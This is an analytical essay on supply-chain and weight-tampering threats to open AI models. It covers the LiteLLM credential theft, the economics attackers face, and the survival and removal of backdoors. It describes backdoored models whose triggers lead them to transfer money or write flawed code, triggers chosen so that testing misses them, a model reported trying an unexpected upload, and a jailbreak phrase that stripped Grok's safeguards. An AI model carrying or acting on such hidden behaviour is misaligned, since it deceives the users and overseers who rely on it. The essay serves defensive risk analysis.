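An attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 shows how much damage stolen credentials can do to AI developers without involving a model. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) puts the package's downloads at roughly three million a day.

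The attack on LiteLLM began when attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically whenever they prepared a release. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that every step of the release process shared one environment, which also contained the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM, so the compromised scanner could read them. On 24 March the attackers used the passwords to publish two malicious versions directly on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's source code remained clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

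The malicious versions searched for more credentials, including cloud keys, database passwords and the keys that developers use to log in to servers, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). They were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. InfoQ reports more than 40,000 downloads of a compromised version. That is plausible, since the package normally has three million downloads a day, or about 83,000 in 40 minutes, and many users stay on older versions. Many of these downloads would have come from automated builds on temporary machines, but such machines often hold valuable credentials.

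Datadog Security Labs traces the attackers from Trivy to the JavaScript package index npm, the internal code of Trivy's developer, the security company Checkmarx and then LiteLLM. Three days later they hit Telnyx, a package for telephone services. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes both PyPI compromises to a token exposed through Trivy.

Altered weights in an ordinary chat model don't spread like this. A backdoor in the weights may mislead the model's users, but it doesn't collect the passwords an attacker needs to reach another publisher. An attacker can also use or sell each stolen credential straight away.

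The attack was discovered quickly largely because of luck. A bug in the malware kept starting new processes until a machine crashed. Without the crash, the malware might well have lasted longer than 40 minutes, though Trend Micro probably goes too far in arguing that nobody would have noticed it if the attackers had written better code, because it also sent data to an unfamiliar domain. FutureSearch, which published *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), was the first to report the problem to PyPI, so an outside user noticed it before the publisher did.

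### Credential theft as a rival and an aid to tampering

For most thieves, a stolen credential is valuable even if they never tamper with a model. It may give access to private models, customer data or cloud computers that can mine cryptocurrency. Uploading an altered model puts that access at risk because the publisher may notice and revoke the token, so someone who is quietly copying private models has good reason not to upload anything.

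A stolen credential also solves the tamperer's biggest problem, distribution. PoisonGPT's altered weights were downloaded about 40 times. An attacker with one of the tokens Lanyado found could have sent them to the users of a model with millions of downloads.

Weight tampering depends more on stolen credentials and borrowed names than they depend on it. Stolen credentials would keep almost all their value even if nobody could tamper with weights. But if nobody could steal or borrow a publisher's name, a tampered model would have to attract users on its own merits. Some uncensored models from unknown uploaders do, but the companies with the most to lose are less likely to use them. Better protection for publishers' accounts would therefore reduce both threats, while better backdoor detection would do almost nothing about stolen passwords.

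### Replacing a popular checkpoint

Suppose an intruder steals a token that can write to the account of a well-known developer. The developer's chat model is a safetensors file with 30,000 downloads a day. The intruder can change it for one day before the developer notices and restores the original. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The intruder could add a malicious Python file, which would run only for users who allow custom code. If 2 per cent of users do, the intruder gets into 600 machines and can steal passwords from them within minutes. Restoring the original model would not undo the theft.

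If the intruder replaces the weights instead, all 30,000 downloads contain the backdoor, and nobody has to grant any permission. The developer then warns its users, and 95 per cent of the altered copies disappear, leaving 1,500. If each handles 100 conversations a day and the trigger occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the backdoor activates 15 times a day, or about 5,500 times a year. If one activation in 100 does something useful for the intruder, the intruder has about 55 successes spread over the year, mostly in places they can't see.

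| | Malicious code | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads in one day | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Affected after the repair | 600 machines with stolen passwords | 1,500 copies still in use |
| Useful results in a year | Up to 600, nearly all on the first day | About 55 |

An intruder who wants money would choose the code unless hardly anyone allows custom code. If only one user in 1,000 allows it, the malicious file reaches just 30 machines, and the altered weights become a slightly better choice. An intruder would also choose the weights if the goal is to influence what a model writes for a particular kind of user, and not to steal passwords.

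The example assumes that the developer discovers both changes equally quickly, although malware is more conspicuous than a backdoor with a rare trigger and would probably be found sooner. But even if nobody noticed the backdoor, the developer's records would show that someone had replaced several gigabytes of weights, and the new file's fingerprint would differ from the old one's. How long the altered weights last therefore depends mainly on whether anybody checks those records. They could last for months if the developer finished the model a year ago and no longer maintains it.

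Timing could matter even more, because volunteers often make quantized copies of a popular model soon after its release. If they converted the altered version, the backdoor might survive, as some did in Dabholkar and colleagues' experiments, and end up in copies published under the volunteers' names. Restoring the developer's file wouldn't repair those copies. A malicious Python file wouldn't carry over to a GGUF copy, because the format has no place for it. So an intruder who wanted to reach people running quantized copies at home would have a practical reason to alter the weights.

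The intruder could both add malicious code and alter the weights, but the code would make the altered weights more likely to be found. Once the code was discovered, the developer would examine everything uploaded with the stolen token, including the weights.

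## Which attackers would choose to tamper with weights

Ordinary criminals are unlikely to tamper with weights, however well it works in experiments, because malicious code and stolen credentials achieve the same goals with fewer resources. This reasoning is much less convincing for an attacker who can wait for years or who wants to change what a model writes.

### How attackers choose their methods

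The argument extends an older criticism of research on machine learning security. Researchers often fool a model by using its weights to calculate a small change to an input that will produce a wrong answer. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers use much simpler tactics, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to defences against this method. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using this method to get past an intrusion detector, but it takes the claim from Apruzzese and colleagues and so adds no new evidence.

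*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) suggests that adversarial attacks are rare because the attacker would have to know everything about the victim's system. That explanation doesn't apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download one and study all of it. The paper also points out that an attacker with an easier method doesn't need to attack the model, which is just as true of tampering with weights.

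The best data on attackers' choices concern ordinary software flaws. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, started from the observation that attackers on the web used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. Their explanation is that turning a flaw into a working attack has a large cost, which the attacker has to pay in advance. Suppose that a share θ of *N* machines has a certain flaw, and that owners install fixes at a rate λ. The number of machines still open to attack after time *t* is

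*N* θ e^(−λ*t*).

An attacker with a working method keeps using it until this number falls far enough that a new method would earn back its cost.

Allodi and colleagues tested the model on two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec. As the model predicts, attackers preferred flaws that were easy to exploit, and they rarely developed a second attack on the same version of a program. About 20 per cent of pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploits. The one exception was Internet Explorer 7, where attackers did adopt a second exploit, but its code was almost a copy of the first. The data can't rule out another explanation, that very few people can write exploits and those few are busy.

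If people who spread malicious models behave in the same way, two developments could lead them to alter weights. Safe file formats and restricted loading could become universal, which would stop hidden programs from working on most machines. Or somebody could release a tool that makes tampering with weights as easy as copying an existing attack.

The model describes attackers who go after large numbers of interchangeable victims. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) notes that attacks tailored to one target are much less common, and that researchers know less about the people behind them. These attackers may not start with the cheapest method. *Modelling the costs and benefits of Honeynets*, a paper about decoy computers, raises the possibility that an attacker whose priority is to avoid detection will use the best and most expensive tools first. There is good evidence that criminals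 who attack in bulk choose the cheapest method, but little evidence about whether targeted attackers such as spies do the same.

### What an attacker earns from each method

The cost of altering weights has fallen so far that it no longer explains much. Dabholkar and colleagues' backdoors cost less than $30 each, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes another method that requires no retraining. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) offers a simple formula for comparing attacks:

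value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of preparing the attack.

The fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency brought in about $5,000 from 32,000 downloads, or 16 cents per download. At that rate, an attacker would earn back $30 in preparation costs after about 190 downloads. The profit and the number of victims therefore matter far more than the cost of preparation, and malicious code has an advantage in both. A cryptominer pays its owner automatically, while a tampered model earns nothing until the trigger occurs and the attacker finds out about it and turns the result into money.

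An example with invented inputs shows how much the number of victims can vary. A success here is a downloaded copy that does what the attacker wanted:

successes = downloads × share run in a vulnerable setting × share in which the trigger occurs × success rate.

An attacker who plants malicious code needs a machine whose software will execute it, while one who alters weights needs the model to be used for a task where the altered output could do harm, such as writing software that someone will run.

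| | Malicious code | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share run in a vulnerable setting | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Share in which the trigger occurs | 1 | 0.5 |
| Success rate | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Successes from 2,400 downloads | 960 | 54 |
| Days before discovery | 4 | 180 |
| Successes at 300 downloads a day until discovery | 480 | 1,215 |

With 2,400 downloads each, about as many as Düzgün's five malicious models had, the code produces almost 18 times as many successes as the altered weights. If downloads continue at 300 a day until someone discovers the attack, the altered weights produce more than twice as many successes as the code.

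Time to discovery reverses the ranking. Each download produces an average of 0.4 successes for the code and 0.0225 for the weights, so the weights produce more successes only if they go undiscovered for about 18 times as long as the code. If the code is discovered after four days, the weights would have to go undiscovered for about 71 days.

The four-day figure for code is realistic. PyPI blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM after about 40 minutes, and the reverse shell disguised as a Qwen2 model was online for three days before the people who found it reported it. The 180-day figure for altered weights is a guess, because there is no record of a checkpoint tampered with by an attacker. A user who compares the file with a clean copy could find the tampering on the first day, although Tanveer cautions that this may not work for every edit. If nobody compares them, the tampering could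 last for years.

The example also understates the code's successes, because it allows the attacker only one upload. The cryptominer's operator put up 19 more repositories within days of the first takedowns. Three uploads that last four days each would produce 1,440 successes, more than the altered weights produce in six months. Durability therefore matters little to an attacker who can keep opening new accounts, and far more to one who has a single chance, such as the holder of a stolen token for a famous account.

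### Goals that depend on what the model writes

Altered weights can do some things that malicious code can't easily do, such as making a model give slanted answers or write insecure code for selected customers. A program that steals passwords doesn't change the model's output, although an intruder who controls the machine could go on to do so. Altering the chat template is an easier way to change output, but it only works if the victim uses the template that comes with the model.

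Weight tampering remains useful against targets that accept no outside code or templates. Suppose a government agency runs an open-weight model on a network with no internet connection, imports only safetensors files, and writes everything else itself. A malicious Python file would never run there, and a stolen password could not be sent out. Altered weights would still load, and the model could then give bad advice or insert flaws into software that the agency later uses elsewhere.

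But the attacker couldn't watch the model or send it a trigger phrase, so the trigger would have to come from the agency's normal work or through some channel that remains open. Banerjee, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, imagines a drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker on the battlefield and then malfunctions. The enemy could cause the malfunction by placing the marker where the drone would see it, without any connection to the drone's software.

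This is a small group of targets, though it includes some of the most valuable ones. How much it matters depends on who is attacking:

| Attacker | Goal | Patience | Access | Cost of exposure | Easier alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves and cryptominers | Money | Days or weeks | Their own uploads, sometimes a stolen token | A closed account | Malicious code |
| Competitors | A rival's customers | Months | Usually only their own models | Lawsuits and lost customers | Publicising a rival's faults |
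| Insiders at a developer | Revenge, politics or a bribe | Varies | Training data, weights and system prompts | Dismissal or prosecution | Editing the system prompt |
| Influence operations | Slanted answers | Years | The public web | Low | Publishing web pages |
| States without a hold over the developer | Spying or sabotage | Years | Stolen credentials and recruited insiders | Moderate | Ordinary hacking |
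| States with leverage over the developer | Spying or sabotage | Years | The developer's own training process | Very high | Ordinary hacking |

### Thieves and cryptominers

Thieves have the least reason to tamper with weights, since recent attacks have succeeded without it. In June 2026 a worm called Miasma spread through software that developers use. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the attackers first hijacked an automated publishing system's credentials and poisoned 32 packages published under a Red Hat name. The malicious versions carried valid signatures. The worm later reached dozens of Microsoft's code repositories. Microsoft restored them and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded the affected content, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*.

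In Microsoft's repositories, developers' everyday AI coding tools ran the malicious code, so the thieves exploited AI tools without changing any model. Miasma was a variant of a toolkit released publicly a month earlier. Allodi and colleagues would predict this kind of reuse, which suggests that a free, reliable kit for altering weights would be a more important warning sign than another research paper. Thieves with such a kit would still need a way to make money from the altered models.

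An attacker who needs to get past a model is a partial exception. A spammer might want a content filter that lets certain pictures through, as the image checkers altered by Dabholkar and colleagues did. But the spammer would have to get the platform to install the altered filter. It is probably easier to change the picture at random until the existing filter accepts it, which requires no knowledge of the model. *A No-Defense Defense* makes the same point about intruders who want to avoid detection on a network.

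### Competitors

A company could alter a copy of a rival's model to make the rival look bad, or secretly train its own model to favour its own products. Making the change carries little risk of exposure. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can alter an open-weight model without a cloud account or any records at a provider, which makes it harder to deter them by threatening to identify them. The company faces more risk when it distributes the model, and it has more to lose from a lawsuit than an anonymous thief does.

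A company can also profit from suspicion of a rival without tampering with anything. In July 2026 the Chinese authorities flagged Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a security back door. *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) lists competing products from ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu that stood to gain. If an accusation can drive customers to a company's rivals, proof that the company had tampered with a model would presumably drive many more to them.

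### Insiders at a developer

An insider doesn't need to attract downloads, because the developer's customers will use whatever the developer releases. For many insiders, the easiest thing to change is the system prompt, the instructions a company gives its model before each conversation. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

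The change took effect immediately and required no training, but users were discussing it the same day, and it was easy to reverse. An insider who wanted a lasting effect would have to be more careful. Changing the company's system prompt also wouldn't affect people who download the weights, because they write their own prompts.

Banerjee considers the later stages of training the best opportunity for such an insider. The data used in those stages is mostly private, so outsiders can't easily poison it, but an insider can study the company's filters and write examples that pass them. An insider with access to the deployment system could also replace the finished weights with a poisoned version, and no check of the training data would reveal it.

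Banerjee is less worried about insiders who edit the weights directly, because developers save copies throughout training and a sudden loss of quality would stand out. Crude damage, such as setting many weights to zero, would cause such a loss. A small, targeted edit might not, since Tanveer's altered copy of Phi-2 made almost the same predictions as the original. Comparing the files would expose such an edit, but Banerjee notes that developers can have the information to detect an attack without looking for one.

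### Influence operations

People who want to spread a political message have a strong interest in what models write, but publishing web pages is a cheap alternative to tampering with weights. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a page can affect their answers. *Дослідження* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the think tank Demos calls one form of this "RAG poisoning". The operator puts false material on credible-looking sites so that chatbots will treat it as reliable.

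The best-known example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that have published millions of articles in a form suited to AI companies' web crawlers. Its effect is disputed. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) first raised the alarm in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, finding that ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. NewsGuard, the monitoring organisation that published the audit, didn't release the questions, so nobody could repeat it.

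*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports a much larger test, which put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. On questions about stories the Kremlin was promoting, less than 10 per cent of the answers agreed with the Kremlin's version. The rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

Other audits found much higher rates, mainly because they asked about different things. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined subjects that mainstream news hardly covers, and two models each repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of their 128 answers. Demos asked five models about claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52 per cent directly refuted them. These results are compatible with Greene and Shapiro's. Someone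 who publishes false stories has a good chance of influencing answers on subjects that few others write about, and much less chance elsewhere.

The evidence that these sites have changed any model's weights is weak. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a small study, attributes chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites to gaps in reliable information rather than manipulation. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, analysed 18,263 answers about the Latvian election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6 per cent of answers in Russian, 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. But the Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of those citations, and most were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The rate also didn't rise before the election, as it might have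 in a coordinated campaign.

The Latvian results suggest that gaps in coverage aren't the whole explanation, because the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. Another possible explanation is that chatbots find a lot of Russian state media when they search in Russian. The think tank ISD found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of the answers it tested, but it concludes that researchers don't have enough data to tell whether large-scale manipulation of training is happening.

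In at least one case, public text does seem to have given a model a trigger. Banerjee reports that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator posted so many "jailbreaks" (prompts that get models to ignore their rules) on X that typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove Grok 4's safeguards. Banerjee attributes this to the posts in Grok's training data, though Grok can also search X, which might have had the same effect. Pliny apparently didn't intend this, so it wasn't tampering, but an attacker could try to do the same thing on purpose.

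Unlike an altered checkpoint, web pages can also influence ChatGPT, Gemini and other closed models, whose weights an outsider can't touch, and they can influence the next version too. Ridl, a publication about Russian politics, argues that poisoning the data is Russia's only viable strategy because, unlike China, it has no globally competitive model of its own. That overstates the case, since Russian operatives could republish somebody else's model with a slant, but they would have to find users for it. Banerjee adds that a general political slant is fairly easy to detect, because it appears whenever anyone asks about politics. An influence operation that tampered with weights would therefore do more work to reach fewer people, and testers would probably find the bias.

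### States

States are the attackers most likely to want what altered weights can do. They have sabotaged rivals' technology before by introducing subtle flaws. In Operation Merlin, the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Banerjee notes that the public knows of few such operations, but that the most successful ones stay secret.

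A state that has no leverage over a model's developer faces the same problem as any other outsider in getting altered weights to its target. It can steal a publisher's token or recruit an employee, and it has time to wait. But intelligence services already have many ways to break into networks, and those methods give them documents and control, while altered weights only change a model's answers. Altering weights makes sense for them mainly when the target is a closed network or when they want the harm to look like a mistake.

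A state with leverage over a model developer could use tampered weights to reach the developer's existing users. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. According to Luria, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over a year. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. If the government asked a developer to add a backdoor, the usual checks on a download wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

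There is a precedent for a state using a supplier this way, though not a Chinese one. In 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, then sold weakened machines to dozens of governments for decades. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the operation in 2020. It shows that a state can patiently exploit a trusted product and keep the secret for a long time. However, researchers can run millions of automated tests on an open-weight model, which Crypto AG's customers couldn't do with their machines.

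The main deterrent is the loss that exposure would cause. If *e* is the chance that someone exposes a backdoor and *L* is the resulting loss, the operation has to be worth more than *e* × *L*. For a thief with a throwaway account, *L* is close to zero. For the Chinese government, it could include the foreign business of every Chinese AI company, since customers would have little reason to believe that only one model was affected. Exposure of ordinary hacking usually does a government much less harm, because foreign governments already expect it from a rival.

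The loss depends on whether investigators could prove intent, which they may not be able to do. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere reported that when it asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting attacks, the model instead tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address. The model had written in its visible reasoning that it would not use tools. Cohere's test environment blocked the connection, according to Wes (2026) in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*.

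Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes replaying the same moment 64 times, and according to Wes the destinations varied. This makes a backdoor less likely, because one designed to steal data would normally send it somewhere the attacker controls. Still, a single strange action led people to suspect a backdoor, and a real one could be mistaken for the same kind of confusion. The weaker code that Qwen3-Coder writes for some customers is just as ambiguous.

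A state also has to decide how often the backdoor should activate. Banerjee begins with a fictional attack in which a coding agent writes vulnerable code whenever it recognises American software, but doubts it would work, because testing before release would probably reveal such a common trigger. A trigger such as the text "var_47" would be much harder to find, but would affect only code that contains it.

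Banerjee proposes that the spies first break into a few important codebases and plant the trigger there. This would keep the backdoor inactive everywhere else, but it requires the kind of intrusion that the backdoor was supposed to replace, since spies who can already edit the code could insert the flaw themselves. The altered model could, however, keep introducing new flaws after programmers fixed the old ones, and each would look like an ordinary AI mistake.

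## Which deployments are exposed and which precautions help

How much harm a tampered checkpoint could do depends on where it comes from, what the model can do, and whether anyone checks its output. Multiplying the three gives a rough measure of a user's exposure:

exposure = *p* × *d* × *u*

Here *p* is the probability that the checkpoint contains hidden behaviour, *d* is the damage the model's output could do with its permissions, and *u* is the share of harmful outputs that take effect before anyone catches them.

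Nobody knows *p* for any source, but it cancels out when comparing two users who run the same file. If one company catches nine in ten harmful outputs and another with the same permissions catches none, the second is ten times as exposed. Exposure can also be low when one factor is very small, even if the other two are large. For example, a stranger's model poses little threat if it only suggests recipes to someone who reads them before cooking.

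The factors aren't entirely independent. An attacker who expects a code review will plant flaws that reviewers tend to miss, which raises *u*. The formula is still good enough to rank typical users, from most to least exposed to tampered weights:

| User | Source of the weights | What the model can do | Who checks the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team adding an unknown adapter to its product | A stranger | Whatever the product allows | Automated tests and a few staff |
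| Hobbyist chatting with an anonymous "uncensored" quantized copy | A stranger | Write text | The hobbyist, who reads every answer |
| Firm running an official release | A known developer | Answer customers or write code | Staff, who see a small sample |
| Developer training on another model's output | A known developer, through text only | Depends on the new model | The developer, who can filter the text |
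| Company calling a hosted model | A known developer and a host | Answer customers or write code | Staff, who see a small sample |

The team with the adapter ranks first because it gives a stranger's weights access to company systems. The hobbyist and the firm could easily swap places, since the firm has more to lose and checks less, and it ranks lower only because its model comes from a better source. A hobbyist who connects the same copy to an agent with access to personal files belongs at the top with the adapter team. For hobbyists, though, malicious code and altered templates are more immediate dangers than tampered weights, and the trojan campaign that Düzgün found in November targeted these users.

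A company that calls a hosted model is the least exposed because the host chooses the files and runs the loading software. An outside attacker would have to get past the host first, and malicious code in a download would run on the host's machines. But the company can't inspect the files or software itself, and Saraf and Balassiano's test of Google's and Microsoft's catalogues showed that a host can end up with a bad model too.

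### Official releases and Finding 1 of the House report

The joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the China select committee describes several firms that run official releases. Its first finding is that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. A firm can download the weights without any commercial relationship with the developer, as Bot Mutiny explains. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending is a poor measure of adoption.

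Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Staff could not read all of these. Suppose a backdoor affected one summary in 10,000, or 25 a day, and someone checked 1 per cent of the summaries at random. The checker would see an affected summary about once every four days, and would still have to notice that it was wrong. But a misleading summary of a support call does limited damage.

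According to IANS, the committees accept that hosting the models on American servers makes it much less likely that user data will go directly to China. But this doesn't change the weights, so any tampering with them would remain.

DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. A firm that discovered a backdoor in a model that was hard to replace could have to choose between running it for months and shutting down part of its business.

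The third company, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base. Until then, Cursor's customers couldn't take the source into account. This may be common among large models. Most American open-weight models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, conversions or other adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article about a Hugging Face report.

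The House report also gives a figure of 41 per cent for the Chinese share of downloads from the leading hub over the preceding year. Hugging Face (2026) had published the same percentage in March, but people all over the world download from its hub, so the figure doesn't measure American adoption. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, put the share at only 17.1 per cent for the year to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day, included only models less than a year old, and listed groups that convert other people's models as developers in their own right. Neither these figures nor three case studies can show how many companies deploy the models.

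### Quantized copies, adapters and uncensored models

Quantized models accounted for 12.2 per cent of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8 per cent the year before, according to Longpre and colleagues. Models made with adapters and similar methods accounted for 8.8 per cent, and merged models, which combine the weights of several others, for 1.3 per cent. These shares come from a sample of the most popular models, which covers about half of all downloads but leaves out most anonymous uploads with a few hundred users.

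A few groups do much of the repackaging. Three of them (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for more than 22 per cent of recent downloads, and lmstudio-community alone for 16.4 per cent. A copy from a well-known group is likely to be safer than one from a stranger, because the group has a reputation to lose and many users who might notice a problem. But an attacker who stole a token for lmstudio-community's account could have affected about one in six of those downloads.

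Uncensored models are the clearest case of people running a stranger's weights. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety training removed, or about one in 455 of its 2.96 million public models. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000, going by the models' names. The publishers disclosed what they had done, so neither figure is a count of tampering.

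People who insist on such a model could use public tools to alter an official release themselves instead of downloading a stranger's version. Their model would be just as capable of helping with a cyberattack, but nobody else would have had the chance to add a backdoor.

腾讯科技 reports that by July 2026, 85.6 per cent of models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 per cent of models accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. An attacker without a trusted name is therefore unlikely to reach many people.

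### Training on another model's output

A developer who trains a new model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, receives only text, not weights. The most direct way for a backdoor to carry over is through answers that display it. If the developer collects 50,000 answers and the trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 prompts (both figures are invented), about five answers will contain the hidden behaviour. Five are probably too few to teach it to the new model, but there would be many more if the trigger were something common in the developer's prompts, such as a request for a web page.

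Training a new model on examples from a trustworthy model doesn't remove the risk. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Boisvert and colleagues in which the attacker altered the material that a trustworthy model read while producing examples, and the new model learned from those examples to leak data. The new model's developer can defend against this by filtering the examples for unexpected actions, which is much easier than searching weights. Filtering can't catch everything, though. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that when both models come from the same base model, the new one can pick up the other's traits, including harmful ones, from filtered text with no visible sign of them.

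### What later processing does to a backdoor

People rarely run a large model exactly as its developer released it, and many build new models from it. By December 2026, developers had derived more than 170,000 models from Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. How far a backdoor in the original model would spread to these derived models depends on how well it survives fine-tuning, merging and quantization.

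Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps that reduce the model's errors on new examples:

*w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*),

where *w* stands for the weights, η sets the size of each step and *L* measures the errors. If no example contains the trigger, nothing in *L* measures what the model does when the trigger appears. Any damage to the backdoor is then a side effect of learning something else. A light fine-tune on legal documents may leave the backdoor intact, while a heavier one may disrupt the weights it depends on.

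The best-known demonstration of a backdoor surviving further training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The experiment showed that developers can't assume safety training removes a backdoor. It is almost three years old, and it wasn't designed to measure how often backdoors survive in general.

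Later results are mixed on whether fine-tuning removes backdoors. Huang and colleagues cite Sha and colleagues (2022), who found that aggressive fine-tuning alone can remove a backdoor in some settings, and Wang and colleagues (2024), whose backdoored agents could stay harmful after fine-tuning on clean data. They also cite Cui and colleagues (2026), who designed backdoors to withstand several rounds of fine-tuning by making the changes that implant the backdoor resemble those made by ordinary training.

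Merging a tampered model with a clean one dilutes the backdoor. If both models started from weights *w*₀ and the tampering added a change *b*, an equal merge contains *w*₀ + *b*/2 plus half of whatever the clean model had learned. Half the change may be too little for the trigger to work, and one of the removal methods that Huang and colleagues review mixes in clean weights for this reason. An attacker who expected a merge could double the original change, though this would make the tampered model easier to detect through comparison.

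Quantization rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. In the simplest version, a weight *w* becomes *s* × round(*w*/*s*), where *s* is the distance between neighbouring values, so it moves by at most *s*/2. Rounding could erase many tiny edits but leave larger ones, which fits Dabholkar and colleagues' finding that only some of their backdoors survived. It could also help an attacker, because a model that behaves normally at full precision might behave differently once its weights are rounded. Testing only the full-precision model would miss this, so it is safer to test the quantized version that will be deployed.

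### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't train the model to ignore it. Huang and colleagues tested an indirect method in August 2026. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this removes the original backdoor too.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, connected to simulated tools for banking, office work and everyday tasks. The original backdoors made the model take actions such as transferring money, changing a password or deleting a folder of login keys. The triggers were the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal style of writing. An attack counted as successful if the model completed the action in the simulation. Before any attempt at removal, the backdoors worked almost every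 time the trigger was present and almost never without it.

A backdoor counted as removed if it afterwards worked in no more than about 5 per cent of tests with its trigger:

| Setting | Original backdoors removed |
|---|---|
| One original, after planting the second backdoor | About 56% of 115 |
| Two to four originals, after planting another backdoor | 28 of 78 (36%) |
| One original, after also training the model to ignore the second trigger | 35 of 40 (88%) |
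| Several originals, none of their triggers known, after the same training | 19 of 21 (90%) |
| Several originals, after training the model to ignore one known trigger | 52 of the 60 others (87%) |

Planting the second backdoor was often enough to remove the original one. In about 19 per cent of cases, though, the original trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action instead of its own. In another 15 per cent the original backdoor survived in full, and in 10 per cent it survived in part. The second round of training removed nearly all of the original backdoors that had survived.

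The 87 per cent figure applies when the defender already knows one of the attacker's triggers, which would be unusual. A developer's blog post about OpenAI's Codex coding agent, also called *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics*, wrongly presents it as the rate for unknown backdoors. The relevant result for most defenders is 19 of 21, a similar rate from a much smaller sample.

If these rates held elsewhere, the treatment would cut *p* to roughly an eighth of its original value. That would be impressive for a defender who knows nothing about the backdoor, but the reduction will probably be smaller in practice. The experiments used one fairly small model and one simulated set of tools, and the backdoors were not built to resist removal. The model also wrote a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. That shared phrase, which a real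 attacker would leave out, may explain why no original backdoor survived in full when the defender's trigger was of the same type.

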